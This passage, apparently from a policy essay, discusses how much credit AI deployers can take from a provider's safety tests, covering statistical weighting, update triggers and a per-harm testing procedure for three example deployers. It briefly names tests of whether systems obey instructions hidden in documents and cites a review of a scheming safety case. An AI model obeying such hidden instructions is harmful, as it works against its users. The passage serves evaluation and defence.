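Suppose the provider ran 10,000 hard requests and the model answered 2% of them harmfully. The agency draws 500 of these requests at random. The original model fails 10 of them (2%) and the agency's chatbot fails 20 (4%), so D is about 0.0063. The provider's 10,000 tests should then count as about 78. If the provider had run only 1,000, they would count as 73. Because the two systems differ, no number of provider tests could count as more than 79, so a larger provider test would add almost nothing.

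If the chatbot and the original model had instead got the same verdict on all 500 requests, then by the 3/n rule they would differ on at most 0.6% of such requests. The chatbot's failure rate could be as high as 2.6%, and at that rate the provider's 10,000 tests should count as about 600, which makes w about 0.06. The agency could use the same weight for the provider's clean tests, but only if it assumed that the two systems differ no more on ordinary requests than on hard ones.

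Giving earlier data full weight can be worse than ignoring it when it doesn't match the new data. In one of Reznik's exact calculations, 1,000 earlier observations had a success rate of 30% and the new data had a rate of 50%. The penalty for inaccurate predictions was 3.2 units with the best weight, about 0.005, and 67.4 units with full weight.

A rough estimate of D is usually good enough, because using twice the best weight adds only about 0.15 units to the penalty. But Reznik's measure doesn't penalize wrongly clearing a dangerous system more than wrongly rejecting a safe one, so an agency that considers the first error worse should choose a smaller weight.

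Statisticians can also let the data determine w. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen (2023) proved that, for a common family of models, the learned weight shrinks to zero as samples grow if the sources differ at all. Shen also proved that the weight doesn't reach full credit even when the sources match. Reznik argues that the shrinking is correct, because w falls while the number of tests credited stays at its limit. The missing credit when sources match is a real loss.

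### A shorter list with a new trigger

Inheritance mainly reduces the scope of testing. A deployer that relies on the provider's weapons tests has one fewer area to test itself, but its evidence then depends on the provider's version, so the provider's next update has to trigger a review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists updates outside the system owner's control among the reasons fixed evidence goes out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that without managed versions and regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything, evidence about one version guarantees nothing about the next.

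Frequent updates can remove much of the saving if the provider doesn't publish new results for each version. Suppose the provider updates the chatbot's model six times a year and the agency needs 3,000 clean tests each time, or 18,000 a year. With a credit of 1,000 tests for every version, the agency would run 12,000. If the provider published new results for only two of the six versions, the agency would run 16,000, and its saving would fall from a third to a ninth.

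*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes recording each test result with the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of what the result depends on, so that a change cancels only the results that depend on the changed part. If the agency replaced the tool that suspends payments, it would have to repeat the tests of that tool but could keep the results on Spanish answers.

It is hard to know which test results depend on which parts of a system. For example, an agency might assume that its results on tool use don't depend on the wording of the system prompt, but Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments showed that assumption to be wrong. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether his scheme improves decisions.

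### Should high impact lower the credit?

The weight describes how similar a system is to the provider's, so it doesn't change with how much harm the system's failures would do. A higher impact level already affects the calculation by raising the number of tests the agency needs. The agency would need about 30,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.01% for the claims agent. The same credit of 1,000 tests would cover about 3% of those, compared with a third of the 3,000 needed for the chatbot.

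There is still reason to give high-impact systems less credit for inherited results, because the weight given to those results may be wrong. A 14% chance of wrongly clearing a system may be tolerable for a tool that summarises routine meetings, but it is hard to defend for an agent that can stop people's income. High-impact systems also tend to have more tools and permissions, so they usually differ more from what the provider tested.

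However, requiring high-impact deployers to repeat every test would be wasteful. The benefits agency would have to spend money testing what the claims agent knows about nerve agents instead of testing for wrongful suspensions. Hacker and Holweg suggest that duties should grow with both the extent of the modification and the likely harm. If this were applied to each test separately, the agency could rely on inherited results for weapons but not for payments.

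The agency should therefore set w to zero for severe harms that its own system could cause, and use the provider's results only to decide what to test first. It should also rate the harm before considering any safeguards, as Srivastava recommends. Otherwise the agency could call the claims agent moderate-impact because the provider has a filter, then use that lower rating to justify not testing whether the filter works.

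### A procedure for each test

A deployer can go through the harms its system could cause and take these steps for each one:

1. Find out whether the provider tested for this harm. If it didn't, add a test.
2. Check the version, the safeguards, the failure counts and the other conditions for relying on an outside result. If the provider won't supply them, give no credit.
3. List everything in the deployed system that could change the result, such as documents, tools, languages and instructions. If nothing on the list could plausibly matter, skip the test and record the reason.
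4. If something could matter, send a random sample of the provider's requests to the original model and to the deployed system.
5. If the two differ noticeably, or the harm would be severe, run the test in full. If they agree, subtract the measured credit from the number of local tests.
6. Write down what would cancel the decision, including the provider's next update and an expiry date.

A sample can be unnecessary when the harm is severe, since the agency will run the full test anyway. It can also be impossible, because a provider may keep its test requests private and a deployer may not be able to access the original model without the provider's filters. In that case, the agency could ask the provider or an outside evaluator to run the comparison. If neither will, the agency has no measured weight for the inherited results and should use zero.

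### What A, B and C can leave out

The table applies the procedure to the three deployers. "Skip" means relying on the provider's result. "Sample" means comparing the deployed system with the original model on some of the provider's requests. "Full" means running the whole test locally, with no credit for the provider's result. "Add" means writing a test that the provider never ran.

| Test | A, meeting summaries | B, benefits chatbot | C, claims agent |
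|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of weapons | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| Refusing harmful requests in chat | Skip | Sample, with Spanish versions | Sample |
| Refusing harmful requests when tools are available | Not needed | Not needed | Full |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | Sample | Sample | Full |
| Accuracy on the deployer's own task | Add a small check | Add about 3,000 questions | Add old claims and difficult new ones |
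| Limit on payment suspensions | Not needed | Not needed | Add |
| When to test again | At each update, or after 231 days without one | At each update, or after 73 days without one | At each update, or after 23 days without one |

Deployer A can rely on its provider for most things. The main exception is accuracy, because the provider can't know whether a summary records a decision that nobody made. Staff who attended the meetings could check 50 summaries. If they found no invented decisions, they could rule out a rate above about 6%. This is weak assurance, but perhaps enough for routine meetings. If managers started using the summaries in disciplinary cases, A would need to check many more.

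Deployer B has the most to gain from partial credit. Its users will sometimes ask for harmful things, and the provider has a relevant test, but B has added its own instructions and documents. If a sample of refusal tests shows that these additions make no difference, B can run fewer of those tests and spend the money on testing questions about deadlines and eligibility, for which it can claim no credit. B should include questions in Spanish and repeat the tests whenever the benefit rules change, even if the model stays the same. If the chatbot can search B's internal guidance on fraud checks, the sample should also cover that guidance, because the provider's model never had access to it.

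Deployer C can skip the weapons tests and get some warning from the provider's refusal results. Anything that could stop a payment needs a local test, including forms with hidden instructions, honest forms that are easy to misread, and claims the agent can't settle without a record it isn't allowed to open. If the agent processed 2,000 old claims without a wrongful suspension, the agency could rule out a rate above 0.15% for claims like those. On 100,000 claims a year, that could still mean up to 150 wrongful suspensions, so C needs the limit on suspensions and an official who can reverse them quickly.
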